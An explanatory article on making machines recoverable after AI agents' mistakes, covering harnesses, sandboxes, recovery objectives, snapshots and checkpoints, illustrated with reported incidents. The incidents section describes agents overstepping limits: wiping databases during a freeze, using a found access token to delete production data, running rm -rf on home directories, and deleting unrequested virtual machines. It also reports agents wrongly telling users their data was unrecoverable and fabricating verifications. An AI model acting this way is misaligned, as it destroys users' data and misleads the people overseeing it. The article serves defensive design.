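# Designing AI agents to leave a machine recoverable after their own mistakes

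## What does it mean for an agent to leave a machine recoverable?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands and reading the results. People now let agents install software, edit settings and manage databases on working computers. Some of the agents' mistakes destroy data, stop a machine from starting or make it unreachable. A machine is recoverable if, after such a mistake, someone or something can return it to an acceptable working state within stated limits on time and loss, using means that survived the mistake. System administrators worked on this problem long before language models existed, and most of the tools for it come from their work.

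### The agent, the harness and the administrator account

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as planning a step, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person. The model itself only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. If the model writes a request to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the command and passes the output back to the model for the next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* adds that the harness also determines when to stop. The harness can also apply limits, such as requiring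 a person's approval for certain commands.

On a server, the agent's most general tool is the shell, a program that runs commands typed as lines of text. One short command can erase a disk. To protect the system, Linux lets ordinary accounts change little beyond their own files. The administrator account, called root, can change anything, including the files the machine needs to start. A privileged change is one that requires root's rights, such as installing a new kernel (the core of the operating system) or editing the network settings. Ordinary maintenance involves many privileged changes. According to the release notes for Debian, a widely used version of Linux, installing any software package requires root. An agent that maintains a server therefore has enough access, at least temporarily, to break it.

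Only rough figures exist for how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. At the average rate, a job of 500 calls would include four irreversible ones, though real jobs surely vary. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls one at a time, and a deletion command alone does not show whether a good copy of the file exists elsewhere. The most experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift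 from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong, and by then a destructive command may already have run.

### A shop on a rented server

Suppose a small company runs its online shop on one rented Linux server in a distant data centre. The staff have no keyboard or screen attached to the machine that they could use, so they work on it through SSH, a program that opens a shell over the network. If SSH stops or the network settings break, they have no way in, even if everything else on the machine still works.

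The server runs Debian 12. It holds the shop's web pages and a MariaDB database of products, customers and orders. It takes payments through an outside company and emails each buyer a confirmation. The owner asks an agent to upgrade the server to Debian 13.

The upgrade is routine but risky. According to Debian, it stops services while it replaces their software, and it needs a reboot because it installs a new kernel. The release notes advise administrators to prepare for a machine that fails to restart or bring up its network. For remote upgrades, they recommend a serial terminal, a text connection that works without the server's own network settings, but the shop has not arranged one.

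### Preventing, containing and repairing

While clearing disk space for the upgrade, the agent is about to delete a folder of the shop's product photographs, which it has mistaken for old logs. Prevention would stop the deletion, perhaps because the harness requires the owner's approval. Containment would let the command run but limit what it can affect. For example, the photographs might be out of reach if the agent worked in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, processes and networks its commands can access. Repair would begin after the photographs were deleted, by restoring them from a copy on another machine.

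Prevention and containment fail in different ways. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes sandboxing, which sets the boundary the system can enforce, from permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. If the owner approves the deletion without reading the prompt, the permission check fails, but the sandbox may still protect the photographs. A sandbox that allows access to too much leaves them exposed even if every approval prompt works.

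NIST, the US standards institute, says in its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* that prevention, where feasible and cost-effective, is preferable to recovery. That makes sense for the photographs but helps less with the upgrade, because the owner has asked for the dangerous action. The owner will approve a prompt asking whether to replace the kernel, and a sandbox that keeps the agent away from the live kernel also keeps it from doing the job. The upgrade therefore has to rely more on repair. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a design for safer agents in which three of the principles try to stop harmful actions and another, saving enough state to roll back, deals with any that get through.

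Repair still depends on containment to protect backups. An agent with root access can delete a backup on the same disk as easily as the original, so a backup the agent can erase may be lost in the same mistake as the original.

The cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have issued joint guidance on agents that tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, in the wording quoted by AutoKaam. TechInformed reports that the guidance also covers the danger of giving agents too many privileges. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions and found only 27 that offered rollback, a return to an earlier saved state.

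### Four questions that define recoverability

Anyone can check the claim "We have backups" only once the owner can say which state must be restored, how much recent work the organization may lose, how long the repair may take, and who or what will carry it out.

The right state to restore may be older than the latest save. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a document with an approved version A and a later saved version B that failed a check. A system that always restores the latest save would choose B. In the paper's file tests, restoring the wrong version exactly and then repairing it could still produce a correct final document, so a correct document did not show that the right version had been restored. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules for judging each version, so the tests don't show how well a system would choose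 without them. On the shop server, a copy made halfway through the upgrade would be newer than one made before it, but probably a worse one to restore.

A restored state also has to be consistent. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide for software teams, points out that an agent's later edits often depend on its earlier ones. If the agent renames a function and then updates twelve places that use it, undoing only the renaming breaks all twelve.

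The standard term for the tolerable loss of recent work is the recovery point objective. NIST defines it as the point in time before the disruption to which data can be recovered, given the most recent backup. Suppose the shop copies its database every night at 02:00 and the agent ruins the database at 10:30. Restoring the copy loses eight and a half hours of orders. If the owner can accept losing only fifteen minutes of orders, nightly copies are too infrequent, even if they restore perfectly.

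The recovery time objective is the longest a system can stay unavailable before the effect on everything that depends on it becomes unacceptable. NIST distinguishes it from the maximum tolerable downtime, which is the total outage the owner will accept for the whole business activity. The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter, because work remains after the machine comes back. If a shop can stay closed for four hours and staff need one hour to re-enter lost orders, the server must be back within three. Faster recovery costs more, with a mirrored system that takes over at once being far more expensive than a stored backup tape, and NIST advises weighing that expense against the cost of the outage.

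The last question is who performs the repair. The agent can do it only while its commands still reach the machine. Otherwise, an automatic mechanism on the server, the owner, or the hosting company's staff must do it, and each of these needs access and instructions that someone prepared beforehand. Whoever does the repair, the agent's statement that all is well should not be taken as proof. Anthropic makes the same distinction when testing agents. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the shop, the equivalent check is whether a customer's order goes through.

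### Why "reversible" and "recoverable" differ

In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a tighter definition: an action *a* must have an inverse action *a*⁻¹, such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ has the same effect as doing nothing. By this definition, renaming a file is reversible because it can be renamed back, but deleting a file is not, because no command can reconstruct its contents from what remains. The deleted file is still recoverable, though, if there is a good copy on another machine.

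The copy was arguably part of the initial state all along, which would make the deletion reversible under the planning definition too. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on more than the command. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) base their definition on the circumstances. Exact restoration requires a full record of the prior state, existing authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. Rating real tools by these standards also depends heavily on assumptions. One of the two authors, working largely from AI suggestions, reviewed 148 tools and agreed with the paper's draft labels on 75. The differences arose partly from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and who might have observed the change.

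A reversible change can also leave a machine unrecoverable. Suppose the agent adds a firewall rule that blocks SSH. One short command would remove the rule, but nobody can log in to run it, so the shop has lost its server unless there is another way in.

The owner doesn't always want exact restoration, either. Waghmare and Sufi tested cases in which someone else added legitimate work after the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy brought back the original contents but erased that person's work. In a database, removing a table the agent had created could also delete a row that a colleague had added to it, leaving everything looking exactly as it had before the agent began.

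### The layers of a machine, from easy to hard

The agent's conversation is the easiest thing to rewind because the harness can cut it back to an earlier point. The agent's effects on the world may not be reversible. They fall into seven layers, which the upgrade could damage in different ways. The layers are listed below roughly from easiest to hardest to restore, though good preparation can change the order.

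**Project files** are the shop's own pages and program code. The agent might rewrite the checkout page for the new software and overwrite the owner's customisations. Repairing the damage requires an earlier version of that page and of any files that changed with it.

**System configuration and packages** are the settings and installed software that the shop relies on. The agent might accept a new default configuration for the web server and discard the shop's own. Repair requires both the old settings and compatible software versions. Settings can also stop being applied even when their file is unchanged. On Debian 13, for example, the standard service that applies kernel settings no longer reads `/etc/sysctl.conf`.

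**Running processes** are programs at work in memory. If the shop keeps customers' baskets there, a careless restart empties them. Restoring the baskets requires a saved copy of the memory that matches the files on disk. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that methods that save only files lose the memory, while methods that save only processes or virtual machines do not coordinate what they save with the files on disk.

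A database changes with every order, and its parts have to agree with one another. MariaDB can normally recover from a crash, but only if the same major version is started again. If the agent kills version 10.11 abruptly and then installs 11.8, the new version will not start on the old data. Repairing this means either running 10.11 again so that it can finish its recovery and shut down cleanly, or restoring a separate copy of the data and adding the orders made since then from some other record.

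**The boot chain** is the sequence of programs that starts the machine, ending with the kernel and the system's services. Debian asks for a boot partition of at least 768 MB with about 300 MB free. On an older server with less space, installing a new kernel may fail, and an agent that ignores the error and reboots may leave the machine unable to start. SSH won't help because it runs only once the system is up, so someone has to start the server from a separate rescue system and repair the disk.

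**Network access** can fail while everything else works. Debian warns that the upgrade may change the name of a server's network connection on some hardware, and that it is difficult to predict which machines will be affected. If the shop's settings still use the old name after the reboot, the server will start with all its orders intact but no network connection. The fix may be a single line, but applying it requires out-of-band access, a way into the machine that does not depend on its own network settings or operating system. It is debatable whether this layer is harder to recover than the boot chain, since both may need that kind of access, but a machine that has started normally may show no sign that anything is wrong.

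**Other people's systems** come last because the shop cannot restore them. To test the upgraded checkout, the agent might place an order that charges a real card, or send every past customer a second confirmation. Methods for saving an agent's state can cover anything from its files to a whole running machine, but *Safe to Resume?* (2026) finds that they don't cover outside effects like these. Repairing them depends on the payment company issuing a refund or customers reading a correction. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, because restoring a local file does not withdraw a release that other people already have.

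## How have agents damaged machines, and why did recovery succeed or fail?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, several people reported that an AI agent had wiped their files or databases. Some quickly recovered everything, while others appear to have lost the data permanently. The destructive commands were similar, so the outcome depended mainly on which copies existed and where they were. Recovery failed for one of five reasons: nobody had made a copy, the agent deleted the copy along with the original, the copy was old, nobody could tell what had changed, or nobody could get into the machine.

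Most of the accounts come from social media posts by the people affected, and reporters generally repeated them without seeing the machines. The accounts are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because people publicise dramatic losses but rarely mention uneventful sessions or small losses they quickly repaired, and nobody outside the AI companies knows the total number of sessions. They are still useful for working out how a particular loss happened and which copy, if any, survived.

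### Copies the agent did not know about

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs programs for its users. According to his posts on X at the time, he had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran a command that emptied the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and said the company had backups and a one-click restore for a whole project. He also announced that Replit would separate the development database from the live one.

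William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had a similar experience in November 2026. He asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. While he was away, Claude accidentally deleted the final version of his autumn syllabus and a set of class notes. It left a message, reproduced in Polish in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026), saying that the files were impossible to restore. Baude recovered them from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files on its own servers. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude has not disclosed which Claude model he used or how it reached his files, so the cause of the deletion remains unclear.

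Both agents reported that the data was lost when it was not, probably because an agent can inspect only what its own commands reach. In Baude's case, the surviving versions were on another company's servers. An agent's report that data is gone is therefore weak evidence, and an owner who believes it may start retyping a year of notes, or rebuild a database on the same disk and overwrite whatever was left. The owner of the shop server would do better to write down where every copy is before the upgrade starts, and to consult that list instead of the agent.

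### Backups within reach of the same command

The copies that saved Lemkin and Baude survived because the agent's command did not touch them. PocketOS, a software company, was less fortunate in April 2026, as *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026) describes. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its service, when it found that its login details did not match. It decided to fix the problem itself and searched the program code for an access token, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it send commands to an online service.

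The token the agent found was for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, and it was not limited to staging, although the agent assumed it was. The agent sent Railway a request to delete a storage volume, and Railway's interface carried it out at once, with no typed confirmation, dry run or waiting period. The volume held the production database that customers depended on. Within nine seconds, the same request had destroyed both the database and its backups. The agent afterwards wrote a detailed confession that it had violated its instructions. It is unclear whether PocketOS later got its data back.

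A backup can also be lost with the original if both are in the same folder. In September 2026 a developer alleged on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to Cross, the instructions were "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original." TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer later removed the post. Nobody has independently verified the story.

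The alleged cause is technically plausible. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a cleanup script, written by the agent, that failed to recognise certain Windows links. Cross identifies these as directory junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a different folder elsewhere on the disk. If a test copy contains a junction to the original project, a deletion program that follows the junction instead of just removing it will delete everything in the original.

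The script also destroyed the project's local Git history. Git, the program most developers use to keep earlier versions of their code, normally stores them in a hidden folder inside the project. Developers can use those versions to undo a bad edit, but deleting the whole project usually deletes them too. A copy on another server would have survived, but it is not clear whether the developer had one.

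### Three losses with GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, three developers reported losses while using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model available in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Ticong (2026) collected their accounts in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

Joey Kudish said the agent had finished the job correctly and then begun a cleanup he had not requested. The agent passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which began deleting files from his home directory. Kudish had backups and expected to recover.

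Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, reported that nearly everything on his Mac was gone. The screenshot he posted shows the agent, Sol, running `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the Trash. By its own account, Sol noticed the problem and stopped the process, but many files were already gone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, offered Shumer help. A few days later, the Chinese technology writer 鹭羽 (2026) described the files as unrecoverable in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*.

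Bruno Lemos asked an agent for a little test data so that he could try out his application on his own computer. According to 鹭羽, the agent produced the data properly, ran some tests and then started clearing data on its own initiative. In Lemos's screenshot, the agent admits that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests run a program together with its database, and they often empty the tables first so that each test starts from a known state. This is harmless with a practice database, but these tests emptied the live one, presumably because the agent's session could connect to it.

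The agent could not restore the database automatically, but Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier. Restoring it would erase up to an hour of his users' changes. An hour may be a tolerable recovery point objective for a small application but ruinous for a busy shop. The backup was recent partly by luck, and if his last one had been from the previous week, he would have lost about a week of changes.

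### OpenAI's explanation and fixes

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, responded on 16 July in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when Codex ran in full-access mode, outside its sandbox and without auto review, a check that rejects high-risk actions. In these cases the model tried to override a setting called `$HOME` to create a temporary directory, and mistakenly deleted `$HOME` itself.

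HOME is an environment variable, a named value that programs look up when they run. It normally holds the path to the user's home directory, such as `/home/anna`. Programs often save their settings there, so a developer who wants a clean test may point HOME at an empty temporary folder and delete that folder afterwards. If an agent changes HOME in one command, the change may lapse when that command ends. Running `rm -rf "$HOME"` next would then delete the user's real files. Each step looks like routine tidying, and the last command would have been correct if HOME had still pointed to the temporary folder.

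This explanation probably covers Shumer's loss, as Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* suggests. It fits the other two less well, because Kudish described a wrong path passed to a subagent, and Lemos's agent emptied database tables without deleting a folder. In both accounts, the agent went on tidying up after it had done what the user asked.

OpenAI knew of that tendency before the release. In the system card, which describes the model's testing, the company warned that Sol could treat actions as permitted unless explicitly prohibited. Sol was also slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected user data alone. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that, according to OpenAI, telling the model to be especially persistent makes the problem worse. Many developers write such instructions because they want the agent to finish the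 job.

On 16 July OpenAI released a first fix, a version of Codex that recognised more forms of forced deletion. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), this detector blocks commands such as `rm -rf $HOME` whatever the user's approval settings. Sottiaux also promised updated instructions for the model, further safeguards in the harness and a detailed post-mortem within days. In the same statement, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, he said such incidents happen "extremely rarely", but gave no number of sessions or losses to support this.

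Two second-hand summaries describe what OpenAI concluded and changed. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (20 August 2026), based on reporting by The Decoder, says the files were lost because a cleanup meant for temporary directories ran on home directories instead. Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI also fixed a way that full-access mode could switch on unintentionally. Before that fix, some users may have been running Codex without protection and not known it. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* gives the same cause and lists two more changes: an instruction to Codex not to reuse system environment variables, and safety training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better behaviour.

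Neither summary reports whether deletions became rarer. The fixes are sensible, but they address one kind of accident. Checking the target of a deletion would have protected Shumer's files and perhaps Kudish's, but not Lemos's data, which was lost through a test suite. A detector for dangerous commands would probably miss a deletion inside a script the agent wrote, which is how the September developer allegedly lost 48,218 files. All of these changes are meant to prevent deletions, and none gives users a copy to restore from.

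Home directories remained at risk with other companies' models. On 26 August, in a post that Campbell (2026) shared, a developer described asking Claude Fable for help with a sandbox. The agent decided to test it by running `rm -rf` on the developer's home directory. The sandbox did not work, and the developer wrote, "It's all gone." Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* apparently concerns the same loss and attributes it to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use one name for different things. Running the test on a folder of worthless files would have exposed the same fault in the sandbox without risking the developer's data.

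### Changes that nobody had recorded

Sometimes an old copy survives, but there is no record of later changes. The GPT-5.6 system card includes a case from inside OpenAI. As 鹭羽 and Ticong describe it, a user told the agent to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the agent could not find them, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their programs and forcibly deleted folders of code in progress. It stopped when the user objected and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

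The work was "uncommitted", meaning that nobody had yet saved it as a version in Git. Git could restore the last committed version, but it had no record of the edits made since. Similarly, a database server restored from last night's backup, without a log of the day's orders, would lose those orders.

Recovery is also harder when there is no record of what the agent did. One Codex user on Windows, who had mainly asked for help with a graphics plugin, later found that a large number of files had disappeared. The user could not find the responsible command in the available records and asked OpenAI to search its logs. Without the command, nobody could say for certain which folder it had targeted, what else it had removed or even whether that session was to blame. A full backup still helps in such a case, but a selective repair, which restores only what the agent damaged and keeps everyone's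 later work, requires knowing what the agent changed.

### No way in

There are fewer public examples of agents making a machine unreachable than of agents deleting files. In 2024 an agent upgraded a researcher's desktop computer without being asked and left it unable to boot. *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint to OpenAI from one customer, lasertiger, alleges that Codex went far beyond a request to reboot a rented Linux server, at a cost of more than $10,000. Systemd starts and supervises almost everything else on most Linux machines, so damage to it could well prevent a server from coming back after a restart.

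*how i took myself offline* (moto-westai, 2026) describes a smaller accident, from March 2026, in the agent's own voice. The agent communicated with people through the messaging services Discord and Telegram. Overnight, an update script replaced the agent's program files and then tried to restart the program, but the restart required administrator rights the script lacked. The old program therefore kept running after its files had been replaced. Its Discord connection failed repeatedly over the next several hours. Telegram began to fail at 10:07, and after that neither channel worked.

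The channels for telling the agent to repair itself depended on the program that needed repairing, so somebody had to reach the machine another way, even though no data had been deleted. The shop's owner would have the same problem if the upgrade broke the server's network settings.

### Where the errors began

In several of these cases the agent was already mistaken before it ran the destructive command. The PocketOS agent believed that its token affected only staging, and Codex treated `$HOME` as a temporary folder. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied how early such errors enter long tasks. It examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, 88 from a public collection called Who&When and seven from another called MAD. Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure.

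In the Who&When runs, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the typical gap before the failure became visible was another two-thirds of the run. Across all 95 runs, the most common fault, at 42%, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as an agent claiming to have checked something it hadn't. Zhao and colleagues' *Failure as a Process* (2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, found the same delay in 1,794 runs by coding agents, where the first error usually came early and its symptoms much later.

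In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In 19 more, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the corresponding gyms as verified. When an agent or a tool flagged a problem, no response completely removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the problem returned in another form.

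No human checked a sample of Claude's labels, although its choice of the first faulty step fell within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the Who&When runs. The two labels also have slightly different definitions, since the human one marks the step whose correction would have saved the run. A larger limitation is that the tasks were question answering and programming in sandboxes, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about how agents damage machines, though it is good evidence about how they go wrong.

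A repair may have to correct the cause of the agent's mistake as well as the damage. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its own state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, they judged that the agent would have repeated the fault, because it lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. They did not rerun the tasks to confirm this, but the same reasoning applies to the shop server. If the agent has misclassified the product photographs as old logs, the owner can restore every photograph from a good backup and lose them all again as soon as the agent resumes, because it still needs the disk space and still treats the photographs as logs.

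## What does a snapshot save, and when should an agent take one?

A snapshot is a saved version of stored data at one moment. If the shop's server had made one before the agent began clearing disk space, the owner could have restored the product photographs within minutes. Making a snapshot usually takes well under a second because the system copies almost nothing at first. For the same reason, the snapshot grows later and is exposed to some of the damage that threatens the original.

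### How copy-on-write works

A disk stores data in small blocks, and the filesystem keeps an index of the blocks that make up each file. Suppose the shop's checkout page fills three blocks, A, B and C. With copy-on-write, changing a block never destroys a version that a snapshot still uses.

| Event | Live page | Snapshot | Blocks in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the snapshot | A, B, C | none | 3 |
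| The server takes a snapshot | A, B, C | A, B, C | 3 |
| The agent edits the middle of the page | A, B2, C | A, B, C | 4 |
| The agent deletes the page | none | A, B, C | 3 |

Taking the snapshot is nearly instant because it only creates a second index that points to the same blocks. In Btrfs, a Linux filesystem with built-in snapshots, this means copying the root of the index, according to Btrfs' *Subvolumes*, although the system first has to write out recent changes still in memory. When the agent edits the page, Btrfs writes the new text to a free block, B2, and points the live page there. Btrfs also counts the references to each stretch of data, so it keeps B while the snapshot still refers to it.

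Deleting the page frees only B2, because the snapshot still holds the other three blocks. Oracle's *Overview of ZFS Snapshots* describes the same behaviour in ZFS, another filesystem of this kind. If the agent on the shop server takes a snapshot and then deletes 5 GB of old logs to make room for the upgrade, it gains almost no free space, so it may look for more files to delete.

LVM, which manages disk volumes underneath the filesystem, instead copies the old data aside before new data overwrites it, as Red Hat's *Snapshot of logical volumes* explains. The administrator reserves space for these copies beforehand, and Red Hat's *Advanced logical volume management* warns that a snapshot becomes invalid once that space is full. With 2 GB reserved, an upgrade that overwrites 3 GB would make the snapshot useless. LVM's newer "thin" snapshots have no such limit, but Red Hat's *Thinly-provisioned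 snapshot volumes* notes that one can fill the pool it shares with other volumes.

A snapshot on the same disk is not a backup, because it shares blocks with the live files. A bad disk sector damages both, and so does a mistaken `dd`, a command that can write straight over a disk. An agent with root access may also be able to delete the snapshot. A snapshot is still a good source for a backup, because its contents don't change while another machine copies it. Btrfs can also send only the differences between two read-only snapshots, which keeps a nightly copy to another server small.

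### Four levels of saved state

File snapshots are one of four ways to save a machine's state. The times below are rough figures from *DeltaBox*, and heavy load can make them much longer.

| Level | What it saves | What it misses | Time to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| File checkpoints in a coding tool | Some or all files in one project | System settings, packages, running programs | 0.1–1 s with Git |
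| Filesystem or volume snapshot (Btrfs, ZFS, LVM) | Every file on that filesystem or volume | Running programs, other filesystems | 0.01–0.1 s |
| Process checkpoint (CRIU) | The memory and open connections of running programs | The contents of files on disk | 0.1–1 s |
| Virtual-machine checkpoint | Memory, programs and kernel, often with the disk | Everything outside the virtual machine | 0.2–2 s |

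A filesystem snapshot includes changes made by any program, which suits an upgrade. It covers only one filesystem or, in Btrfs, one subvolume, which is a section with its own tree of files. A Btrfs snapshot leaves out any subvolume nested inside the one it copies and puts an empty folder in its place. An administrator can therefore give `/var`, where Debian keeps logs and databases, its own subvolume, so that returning the system to its state before the upgrade doesn't also erase the day's orders. But if MariaDB 11.8 has already converted the data, restoring only the system brings back version 10.11, which may be unable to read it.

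CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) freezes a group of running programs and writes their memory to disk. In principle it could preserve the customers' baskets that a restart would empty. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists programs that CRIU cannot save, including those that use most hardware devices, those under a debugger and graphical programs on an ordinary desktop. CRIU needs special options to handle file locks and connections to programs outside the group. The CRIU manual published by Arch Linux calls it "pretty dangerous" to leave a program running after its checkpoint, because the program might then delete files that the saved version needs. Anyone who leaves it running also needs at least a filesystem snapshot.

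A virtual-machine checkpoint avoids most of these problems by saving the whole machine. *Safe to Resume?* describes how E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, briefly pauses the machine and saves its disk and memory together. Firecracker, the software underneath E2B, saves the memory but leaves the disk to a separate snapshot. The shop can use virtual-machine checkpoints only if its rented server is a virtual machine and the hosting company offers them.

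Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how much the missing parts matter. For each of three agents, they took 100 tasks that the agent had already solved, crashed the sandbox once at a random point and restored it. Two of the agents worked on Terminal-Bench, a set of shell tasks. Restoring only the conversation gave a correct result in 13% of tasks for one agent and 8% for the other. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28% and 42%, and adding the running programs raised it to 100% for both. The third agent fixed bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench. Restoring the conversation and files was enough every time, because those tasks rarely leave programs running.

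These were crashes, which are simpler than mistakes because nobody has to decide which state to restore. The experiment also replayed recorded commands, so no model had a chance to notice missing state and repair it. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, with the conversation and files restored, a live model solved 34%, compared with 48% under replay, apparently because some of its repairs made things worse.

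### Coding tools and shell commands

Several coding agents have a built-in undo feature, which people may mistake for a snapshot of everything the agent did. Claude Code makes a checkpoint at each user prompt but tracks only the changes it makes with its file-editing tools. According to Anthropic, rewinding cannot undo changes that shell commands make to files, usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, and skips files that are symbolic or hard links. If a script deleted 48,218 files in September, as the developer alleged, rewinding would not have restored them.

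Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, has the same gap. Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, updated on 17 November 2026, explains that Kiro saves a file when one of its built-in tools changes that file. It does not track changes made by shell commands or by MCP tools, which are outside programs that agents call through a shared protocol. Kiro's *Checkpointing*, an older page about the command-line version, describes a shadow Git repository, kept separate from the project's own Git history. It covers only the working directory, and Kiro deletes it when the session ends.

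According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the company's Hermes Agent saves the project before it edits files and before it runs listed shell commands such as `rm`, `mv` and `dd`, or any command that redirects output into a file. The feature is off by default. It skips the root folder, the user's home directory, folders with more than 50,000 files and single files larger than 10 MB. It makes no checkpoints when the agent's commands run in a container, a common type of sandbox.

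By default, Hermes restores only files whose current contents match what its editing tools last wrote, so that it won't overwrite a person's own work. If the agent damaged a file with `sed -i`, a shell command that edits files in place, Hermes would treat the file as edited by a person and leave it damaged unless the user asked for a full restore with `--all`. If its editing tools have not yet written anything in the project, Hermes does a full restore by default.

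Tabnine's command-line agent makes no checkpoint for shell commands, and none at all when it runs without approval prompts, which is when the user is least likely to catch a mistake. By contrast, *Safe to Resume?* reports that Cline saves the complete workspace after both file edits and terminal commands. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly records all file changes in the workspace each time the model makes a decision.

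Even Cline and AgentRewind don't cover files outside the workspace. The Debian upgrade works almost entirely through shell commands that change those files, so none of these features would restore much of the shop's server. The owner needs a filesystem snapshot or a copy of the whole virtual machine.

### Saving a database while it runs

When a customer places an order, MariaDB changes several records, such as the stock count and the list of orders. A snapshot taken at the wrong moment may contain the new stock count without the order. Such a snapshot is crash-consistent, meaning it holds what the disk would have held if the power had failed at that instant. Databases are built to survive power failures. MariaDB writes its changes to a log, and when it restarts, it uses the log to restore finished transactions and undo unfinished ones.

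Restoring a crash-consistent snapshot therefore usually works, but the snapshot must capture the data and the log at the same instant. If they are in separate subvolumes and the agent snapshots one after the other, the log may not match the data. The owner must also keep the old MariaDB software with the old data, since version 11.8 cannot do this recovery.

An application-consistent snapshot avoids this recovery because the application finishes or pauses its writes first. According to an old manual for Novell's storage software, the software lets outstanding writes finish, takes the snapshot and then allows activity to resume, and nobody needs to check the database's consistency afterward. That probably holds only if the database also finishes or pauses its own writes, because the storage software has access only to the writes that reach it and can't detect a half-entered order.

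For the upgrade, the simplest method is to shut MariaDB down cleanly just before the snapshot. The upgrade would stop it anyway, and either version can open the resulting files. For routine hourly snapshots, a crash-consistent one is more practical, because closing the shop every hour would be excessive. The agent should not copy the files of a running database one by one. The last file may be minutes newer than the first, so the copy would combine files that were never on the disk together, and the log may be unable to repair it.

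### Making frequent checkpoints affordable

An agent may issue hundreds of commands in one job, so taking a checkpoint for each one can add minutes if every checkpoint takes a second or two. Two systems from 2026 reduce this delay, DeltaBox by making each checkpoint faster and Crab by taking fewer of them.

DeltaBox takes advantage of how little changes between an agent's steps. In the bug-fixing tasks its developers studied, an average step changed 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the file data. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top. To roll back, it switches to an earlier stack of layers. To save the memory, it makes a frozen copy of the agent's process, again using copy-on-write, so the copy and the original share memory until one of them changes it. All this happens while the agent waits for the model's next reply, and CRIU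 writes a more durable copy in the background.

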